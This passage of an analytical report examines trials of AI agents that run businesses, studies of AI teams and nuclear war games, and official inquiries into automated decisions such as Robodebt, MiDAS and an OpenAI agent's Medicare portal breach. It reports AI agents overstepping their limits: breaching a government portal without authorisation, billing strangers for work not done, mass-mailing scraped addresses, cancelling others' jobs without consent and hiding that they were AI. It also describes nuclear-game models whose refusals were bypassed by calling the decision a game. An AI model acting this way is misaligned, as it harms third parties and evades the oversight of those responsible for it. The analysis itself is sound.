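The trials were also too short, and their participants too experienced, to provide much evidence about loss of skill. MASAI's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and enrolment lasted 20 months. A radiologist who trains with the software from her first day may never develop the judgement that lets an experienced colleague notice its mistakes. A hospital would have to test its staff regularly without the software, over many years, to detect this.

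Some people drop out before anyone makes a decision about them. In *Better Together*, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it, and data from those who finished can't show whether the others were busy, put off or unable to use the system. Others receive a decision and never challenge it. An institution that counts only successful appeals will miss mistakes in these decisions. If a claimant repays $100 without objecting, its records look the same whether or not she owed the money. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation that had a manager review the AI's rejections, but this finding doesn't show whether the reviews caught any mistakes.

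## Trials in which AI systems make the decisions themselves

In the field studies, a person still decided whom to jail, treat or hire. Other researchers have let AI agents make decisions on their own, mostly in small shops and online businesses, where mistakes do little harm.

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, put an AI agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first month, and a follow-up with the same title (2025) describes a longer second phase. In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop on a San Francisco street and a café in Stockholm. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) covers the shop, and Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) reports the café's finances.

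A startup gave its AI agents fewer restrictions in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* and *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the newest trial, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026, used the latest models from three companies.

| Trial | Model and length | Powers | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
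| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7, about a month | Choose stock, set prices, give discounts | No real emails; Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5, several months | The same, plus web browsing and payment links | A person checked purchases | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6, since April 2026 | Spend $100,000, hire staff, choose stock, set prices and hours | Andon Labs employs the staff and can step in | Sales but no profit by August |
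| Stockholm café | A Google Gemini model, since April 2026 | Spend $21,000, hire staff, order supplies | Protections for staff | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent by mid-May |
| An existing phone app | GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 hours | Control a computer, spend $350 | Small budget, short run | Five new users, no revenue |
| Seven new businesses | Seven models, 72 hours | Control a computer, spend $300 each | Bottleneck Labs voided all invoices | No revenue |
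| Make Me a Million-Bench | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, 77 hours | Spend $1,000 on each of 15 businesses, advertise, take payments | No unsolicited messages; easy refunds | 12 sales; every business lost money |

The losses alone are weak evidence of how well the AI agents decided, because most new shops spend heavily before they earn anything and three days is hardly enough time for any business to find customers. The individual mistakes are more informative, and they need different remedies.

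### Judgement, persuasion and record-keeping

Some decisions were poor even on the information the AI agent had. When a customer offered the first Project Vend shopkeeper $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, the shopkeeper said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. In the second phase, the shopkeeper and an AI "CEO" that supervised it were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January when an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

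Models made worse decisions when Bottleneck Labs told seven of them to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them bulk messages. Participants in Köbis and colleagues' experiments also gave software a goal and let it choose the means, but they could guess that it would cheat. Bottleneck Labs ran each model once and reported the results itself, so its trial shows that such conduct is possible but not how common it is. Make Me a Million-Bench banned unsolicited messages, so it can't show whether newer models would have done the same.

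In that trial, GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it lost an average of only $89 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203. Andon Labs' explanation, as reported in 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), is that Astra calculated, more from pessimism than from data, that doing nothing would be most profitable. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* suggest that about half of Claude's losses came from one business selling funeral programmes. Ranking by profit over 77 hours favours models that do little, because advertising costs money immediately but may not bring customers until later. Similarly, a benefits office that rated its software only on wrongly issued debts would give a perfect score to software that never issued any debts.

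Other losses came from customers who talked the AI agent into bad deals. Anthropic's staff got discount codes and free goods by asking for them. When one employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and said it would stop, but it was offering discounts again within days. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal later persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

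Anthropic introduced the AI "CEO" partly to stop the AI shopkeeper's generosity to customers. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the CEO approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the two agents had many of the same weaknesses because they ran on the same model. An institution that adds a second AI agent as a check may therefore get much less protection than it expects. Anthropic got better results by requiring the shopkeeper to look up costs and delivery times before quoting them.

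Failures of record-keeping look like bad judgement from outside, but the AI agent might have chosen well if it had known the facts. For a time, the first shopkeeper told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The Stockholm café's AI agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days ordered too much bread or none in time. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once. When earlier orders no longer fit, the system has no record of having made them. (The same AI agent also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to Andon Labs' account in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, which is harder to blame on missing records.)

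Better tools may fix much of this. In Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic gave the AI shopkeeper a customer database and showed it what each item had cost, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic also changed the model and the instructions, and its staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed.

### Who dismissed the shop assistant

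In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna, the AI agent running its San Francisco shop, had dismissed an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. A member of Andon's staff told it to look up the policy and later mentioned that the employee had already received warnings. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna still recommended only a formal warning, then agreed to dismissal after further prompting. People at the lab then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

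These people noticed the problem, supplied the evidence, questioned the first answer and approved the last one. They seem to have had most of the real authority, although news reports credited the decision to the AI system. In the benefits office with 200 files a day, the AI system seems to have most of the real authority, although the decisions are credited to people.

The Next Web goes further and says that every important decision at the shop has followed a human prompt, but this seems too strong. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, without always disclosing that it was an AI system. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" about broken tools and strategic questions.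 Logs would be better evidence than Luna's own description. Andon Labs also benefits from publicity about an independent AI manager, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing.

### Teams of AI agents

An institution may divide a large job among several AI agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team makes the same choices as a single agent running on the same model. In one task, the AI had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

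The researchers designed the test so that the AI agents could not catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases on a budget of $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 per cent of them meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445 across all 100, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, half of those with sepsis. The agents therefore had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money. No person reviewed their choice, but the patients were synthetic records and nobody used the programs.

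Each team had one manager and eight programmers, all AI agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. In another task, which involved a trade-off between the number of readers and the amount of misinformation in a news feed, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A hospital therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of the model alone or of the team on a different task.

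Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. AI agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than agents working alone, so they less often discovered that it was missing patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Across the models, a single AI agent scored about 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours.

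This adjustment shows only a correlation. The researchers had another Claude model classify the behaviours from transcripts and told it how each run turned out. That could have made it more likely to find negligence in the bad runs, although it had to support each finding with a quotation. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

The evidence about remedies is stronger, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the results. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Group chats and mutual reviews didn't either, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with a safety lead, a programmer assigned to check the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. This brought the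 sepsis teams back to the level of a single AI agent, though one model still fell 8 points short in the news task. The researchers treated the single AI agent's choice as the right one, but a real hospital would have to decide for itself how much to spend on each additional patient saved.

All these AI agents worked for the same principal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when people with competing requests each have their own. They compared this with one AI agent serving everybody, in 77 simulated scenarios and with up to five models. No person could step in, and each scenario normally ran 20 times. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, where the separate AI agents could message one another:

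| What people shared | One AI agent for all | One for each person | What went wrong | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | Nobody set priorities | A leader that ranked jobs by value |
| A deadline for software changes | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | They finished less valuable changes first | Telling them the order of priority |
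| A full clinic calendar | 84.3% of urgent cases resolved | 70.5% | They offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment | Firm instructions to book the same day |
| A group order or booking | Honoured a particular request about twice as often | | They placed the order before reading messages | Blocking the order until they had read them |

The instructions raised the clinic teams' score to 95.3 per cent, above the shared AI agent's score. But the researchers gave the instructions only to the teams, and the shared agent might have improved with them too.

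The shared AI agent did better by standards that the researchers had set and the users hadn't agreed to, such as how much each computing job was worth. When each person had a separate AI agent, GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, and runs where this happened usually scored higher. A higher total score can therefore leave someone who had no say worse off. A benefits department could serve claimants faster with one shared AI agent, but a claimant who disputes its priorities may still want a representative that works only for her.

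### Simulated nuclear crises

Researchers can't experiment with language models in real crises, so they use games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose, without human approval, from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it.

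Each model played a side 14 times, counting a game against itself as two. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 12 of them, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. These counts may overstate how often the models used the weapons, because they include every action ranked above the threshold, and some of those actions were only threats of a larger strike. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game simulated an accident by replacing its chosen action with a more aggressive one. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

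GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight appearances with a deadline. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a defence ministry that tested a model only in crises without deadlines could badly misjudge how it would act under time pressure.

One objection is that the models were only playing a part. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which tested nine models in a similar game, gives this objection some support. Several of the models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the decision was described as a move in an academic game. A model that launches nuclear weapons in a game might therefore refuse to in a real crisis.

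But the same finding suggests that refusals are a weak safeguard. Military staff use war games to plan, and might describe a real decision to an AI system in much the same way. Someone who wanted an answer could also call a real decision a game. The experiments show what a model will do when a request takes a certain form, but not how often it would do this in a real command post, where the information and instructions would be different.

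Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. That comparison is unfair because real leaders, unlike players in a game, knew that people would die. Comparing the models with people playing the same game would be fairer. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, did something similar with a crisis between the United States and China, and found older language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, where restraint may mean something other than declining to escalate.

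### Budgets, opponents and appeals

A trial can show that an AI agent overspends, but not how an institution would respond. Andon Labs never expected its San Francisco shop to make a profit and can treat the losses as a research cost. If software at a benefits office wasted the same share of the office's budget, the office would have to cut staff or services.

The trials' opponents were also unusually mild. Anthropic's employees tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun and eventually lost interest. A fraudster who makes money from each success has no reason to stop, and could try a message that fooled one office on every other office using the same model. Project Vend's improved results are therefore weak evidence of how well the shopkeeper would withstand organised fraud.

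Hardly anyone affected by these decisions could appeal to someone independent. In the business trials, the closest thing to a right of appeal was that customers in Make Me a Million-Bench could get refunds. The Next Web reports that two visitors to the San Francisco shop spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. They lost little, but a claimant who spends two weeks writing to an unresponsive AI agent may be unable to pay her rent on time.

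Supervision also makes it harder to learn what an unsupervised system would do. In Project Vend, people stopped the onion contract, and they took back control when the AI shopkeeper announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. The results therefore show how an AI agent performed with attentive staff who outnumbered it. A department that replaced 200 officers with software and kept five supervisors would have far fewer chances to catch such mistakes. Trials would be more useful to such a department if they recorded how often people had to step in, but Anthropic's accounts do not give this number.

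Researchers can repeat simulations, which is an advantage over most of the business trials, which ran once. Anthropic's *Project Deal* combined the two approaches by having AI agents trade employees' belongings without asking for approval. It ran four versions of the same market, and only one determined who received the goods.

A benefits office could do something similar with closed cases, including some in which a tribunal later overturned the office's decision. It could have an AI agent decide each case several times and pay testers to try to deceive the agent. This would measure the agent's errors, its consistency and how easily it is deceived before any claimant lost money. It would not show how officers and claimants would change their behaviour once the agent's decisions took effect.

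## Official inquiries and reports of delegated decisions that went wrong

The AI agents in the business trials mostly lost money for companies that could afford it. Official inquiries, audits and lawsuits concern people who had no say, such as benefit claimants, patients and the families of schoolchildren. Investigators can often obtain internal emails and question officials, and so establish who knew about a problem and when.

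### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was roughly A$4,000 per person. A later government appointed a former judge, Catherine Holmes, to run a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to give evidence. She heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

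The scheme compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with the tax office's total for the year. When the two disagreed and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the software used income averaging. It divided the yearly total by the number of fortnights and recalculated the benefit as if the person had earned that amount in each one.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her income evenly, at A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. Under the rule in the earlier benefits-office example, her payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight, so an income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$425. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work and bills her for A$5,525,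 although she owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned the same amount all year. But many benefit recipients don't work standard full-time hours, as an expert who wrote a report for the commission points out in an Austaxpolicy article. Students were particularly exposed to errors because the academic year doesn't line up with the tax year. The method also contradicted the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s, which took account of changes in people's income.

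The software had no discretion. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme and the social services minister put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. Officials kept formal authority over debts, but they had removed the step in which an officer would have asked an employer for payslips. Without it, they lost most of the chance of noticing that a particular debt was false.

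Ministers, department heads and government lawyers could all have stopped the scheme. Holmes found that they had shown remarkably little interest in whether it was legal. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, was the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. Holmes also found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. Morrison rejected that finding.

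Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the royal commissioner's verdict that the Robodebt scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The government refunded the money it had collected and paid compensation to settle a class action, so taxpayers bore most of the financial cost.

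### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than Robodebt by automating findings of fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its MiDAS system could make these findings without anyone reviewing the case. Government Technology reports that the state then demanded a penalty of four times the disputed benefit and collected it by taking people's wages and tax refunds. Someone accused over $1,000 of benefits could owe $5,000, including repayment of the benefits.

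Fraud requires intent, and a claimant may report the wrong week's wages because she misread a form. An officer could find that out by talking to her, but MiDAS had only mismatched records and the answers to a short questionnaire. According to claimants' lawsuits, it sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud.

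Several figures for the system's error rate are in circulation, and they measure different groups of cases.

| Cases checked | Share of fraud findings that didn't hold up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that people appealed, from a state audit in February 2016 | 92% | Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) |
| Cases in the state's first review, published in December 2016 | 93% | Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) |
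| Cases the state reviewed in the first months of 2017 | 47.5% | Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) |
| More than 62,000 cases in which people hadn't appealed, by August 2017 | 70% | WKAR (2017) |

The 70 per cent figure covers the largest group. It also answers a question that counts of successful appeals can't, because none of these people had appealed. The state reversed about 44,000 findings that would have stood if it had waited for complaints. (The review tested whether people had committed fraud, so some of them may still have received too much money.)

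The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum later published a breakdown of these cases by Robert Charette. MiDAS had decided about 40,000 of them without staff, and the state reversed 85 per cent of those. Staff had taken some part in the other 22,600, and the state reversed 44 per cent of those. This is rare evidence on how much human involvement helps in a working agency. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so the figures don't prove that they halved the error rate. The agency still wasn't checking properly if 44 per cent of the fraud accusations involving staff were wrong.

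Michigan refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR reported. In 2022 it also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the false accusations. By then, people had spent years with a fraud finding against them, and some had gone bankrupt. The agency kept using MiDAS but required a person to verify fraud findings.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

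From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score how suspicious applications for childcare benefit were. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores and made the final decisions. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they did not know what to look for.

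One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. An official who treated every file the same way would still have investigated foreigners more often, because the model picked which files she received.

Most of the financial damage came from how the authority recovered money. If parents couldn't document their whole contribution to childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid the last €100 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

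The tax authority also stopped payments to groups of parents because it suspected the childcare agencies they used, without needing a score for each family. The model therefore didn't cause all the harm, and a more accurate model would have left the recovery rule in place. But a high score was more harmful than it would have been in a lenient system, because it exposed a family to an investigation in which a missing receipt could ruin them.

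In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the Dutch childcare benefits scandal an unprecedented injustice, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month. The state has since compensated tens of thousands of parents.

### Health insurers in the United States

The evidence about American health insurers comes mostly from lawsuits and journalists, so much of it is disputed. In a 2023 lawsuit, the families of two patients who had died accused UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing care. The program compares patients with past ones to estimate how long they will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth replied that the tool only guides care and that doctors decide on coverage according to official criteria.

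That reply describes who has formal authority. Journalists at the health news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimate, which is about five hours on a stay of 20 days. If the report is right, employees had little real authority, because they couldn't act on what they found in a patient's file, however carefully they read it.

The plaintiffs say that patients won about 90 per cent of their appeals against these denials, but that only about one in 500 patients appealed. Like Michigan's 92 per cent, the 90 per cent figure can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It still suggests that many patients who never appealed would have won.

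Cigna, another insurer, used software to compare bills with a list of tests and procedures that the company would pay for only with certain diagnoses. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained company records in 2023 showing that doctors had rejected more than 300,000 payments in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process sped up payment for routine claims and didn't deny anyone care, as patients had already received the treatment. But nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added little except formal authority.

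A Senate subcommittee found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, as the company automated more of its process. The increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, but some of the additional denials could have been correct, and the subcommittee didn't re-examine individual patients' files to check.

### The strike on a school in Minab

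On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 people killed, 123 of them children. By June, the United States had not officially admitted causing the deaths, but it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a neighbouring military base.

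American forces were using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with which weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the two countries' forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

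That is one target every 86 seconds. Officers may have spent much longer on each target, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared targets before the war. The figure still shows how much checking the military had to do. Critics soon blamed the school strike on over-reliance on AI.

Evidence that has emerged since points mainly to outdated information. The military had listed the building as part of a naval base. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noted that the site had changed, but the analyst's software wasn't connected to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s, and people have to update it by hand. Officials reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

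Other sources describe a less excusable failure. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's own targeting platform had displayed warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, because a platform can flag a file as old without containing the note that explains what has changed.

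Under American doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and can, but need not, ask specialists to verify the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone requested this before the Minab strike. The commander therefore had a way to catch the error, though it would have taken some time.

Nobody has established publicly that an AI system selected the school. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot like Claude apparently had no decisive role. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people, but added that automation makes more strikes possible and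 so could multiply deadly errors.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. The military could make such mistakes without Maven. According to ProPublica, it had been working on a plan to prevent them, but Trump administration officials sidelined it the year before the war.

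The strongest criticism of the military's use of AI in this case is therefore about speed. If a system produces strike plans faster than people can verify the underlying records, an old error in those records becomes more dangerous, even if the system works perfectly. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had mostly worked as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, thinks leaders mistook a faster pace of strikes for progress towards victory.

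The families in Minab still had no official explanation months later. Investigators gave their findings to the military's Central Command in April, but an official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination, KEYT reports. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not accepted blame or released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. The Pentagon still hadn't released the findings by late November, according to O'Connor.

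### The breach of a Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The institution that owned the portal had never agreed to use the agent. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was running the agent internally without the usual safeguards of its public models and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public files, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information.

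Nobody had authorised the agent to enter the portal. OpenAI had given it a goal and tools, and it chose how to pursue the goal, much as the business agents did when Bottleneck Labs told them to make money. Services Australia, which was responsible for the portal, couldn't supervise or switch off an AI agent that it didn't know about.

Documents that the government tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled:

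| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breached the portal. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident after reviewing billions of past runs. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public. |
| 11 September | Services Australia noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived. |
| 15 September | Its security staff confirmed the vulnerability. |
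| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies had learned of the breach. |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Albanese said this was "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government also lost time, taking nine days to pass the email to the people who coordinate its response to cyberattacks. It made the breach public in late September (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

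The direct harm seems to have been small. But the government depended entirely on OpenAI, whose agent had caused the breach, to discover and report it. If the agent had deleted the records that OpenAI later reviewed, or if OpenAI had never reviewed them, Services Australia might not have found out.

### Scale and the burden of proof

Automation multiplied the number of mistakes in the benefits cases because it let agencies accuse people with little effort. Before Robodebt, the Australian department investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. By late 2016 it was starting about that many investigations each week. An officer who wrongly believed in income averaging could have harmed only the people whose files she handled.

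Errors that all come from one rule are easier to undo once an institution admits them. Australia could cancel hundreds of thousands of debts together because they rested on the same faulty calculation. Correcting the errors has been much slower in the Netherlands, partly because the authorities must work out what officials did in each family's case.

An agency can make so many accusations only if someone else does the checking. Robodebt went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so recipients had to find payslips that were several years old, sometimes from employers that had closed. It shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to show that she didn't owe the money. If she failed to reply, the software treated its average as correct. Michigan's questionnaires and the Dutch demands for receipts had much the same effect.

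Disproving a false debt may cost more than paying it. Someone wrongly billed for $400 who would lose $500 in wages while collecting the documents would sensibly pay. That payment would give the agency's managers one more reason to think the software works.

Agencies can also have a financial reason not to look for errors. The Australian government had counted on savings from Robodebt in its budget, and Michigan's fourfold penalties brought in revenue. A department that has promised money to the treasury has to find it elsewhere if it admits that the debts are false.

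### Warnings and appeals that changed little

In several of these cases, someone identified the problem long before the institution acted.

| Case | Early warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be lawful. | The scheme began in 2015 and ended in November 2019. |
| MiDAS | Agency records showed a data problem more than a year before August 2015. | The software went on making findings alone until that month. |
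| Dutch childcare benefit | In March 2017, a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had wronged a group of parents. | Her superiors set the advice aside, and it became public only in 2020. |
| Minab | In 2019, an analyst noted that the site had changed. | American forces struck it in February 2026. |

The Minab note apparently never reached the people choosing targets, and connecting the databases might have fixed that. In the Australian and Dutch cases, the lawyers' advice reached officials who could have acted on it. Better software would not have helped, because those officials could set the advice aside without giving anyone outside the organisation a reason.

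Outside watchdogs didn't always help either. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, yet it ran for almost three more years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission criticised the offices of the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner as well as the departments. A watchdog that relies on a department's account of its software can reassure the public about a system it hasn't tested.

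Members of Australia's administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging, but the department didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where decisions were published. Successful claimants had their own debts changed, but the software kept producing the same kind of debt for everyone else. The scheme ended only after a claimant took her case to the Federal Court and the government conceded that her debt was invalid.

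In Michigan, many people never reached an appeal. Open Minds reports that the state auditor found the unemployment agency hadn't properly notified people accused of fraud in 2014, so they missed the deadline to appeal. In the same audit, published in April 2016, the auditor told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Appeals can correct errors across a whole system only if people hear about the decision in time, understand the reason for it, and can force the agency to fix similar cases. Some governments have since changed their laws with these failures in mind.

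### What failure reports leave out

Official inquiries can't show how often automated decisions fail, because governments don't set them up to examine systems that work. If 1,000 agencies automate a decision and five of them cause a scandal, inquiries will cover the five at length and reveal almost nothing about the other 995. Inquiries also miss failures that never become scandals, including those where the victims are too few or too poor to sue, or never discover that software made a mistake. Errors in people's favour seldom lead to complaints.

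These reports also usually don't compare the software with people doing the same work. Michigan's cases with human involvement had a 44 per cent error rate, so an agency that scrapped its software and returned to the old procedure would probably accuse people more slowly but might still accuse many of them falsely.

In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) compares American strikes in Somalia before and after the introduction of Maven, an AI system used in military targeting. Shabibi finds that the introduction of AI was associated with more harm to civilians, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. But the Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have increased civilian deaths by itself. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effects of the two changes.

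Hindsight also makes it hard to judge officials who failed to act on a warning. Investigators can search a million documents for the one that predicted the disaster, but an official at the time may have had dozens of warnings, most of which came to nothing. That excuse is weak for Robodebt, because lawyers had raised a basic question of legality that the department should have settled before it sent any letters. It is stronger for a single note about one building among thousands of possible targets, although the risk of missing such a note is also a reason not to strike thousands of targets faster than anyone can check them.

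The causes are also often hard to separate. The Dutch scandal involved a discriminatory model, a harsh recovery rule and a court that upheld that rule. An inquiry can show that each contributed, but it can't determine how many families would have escaped harm without the model. Officials who give evidence may also want to blame the software, while its suppliers may want to blame the officials.

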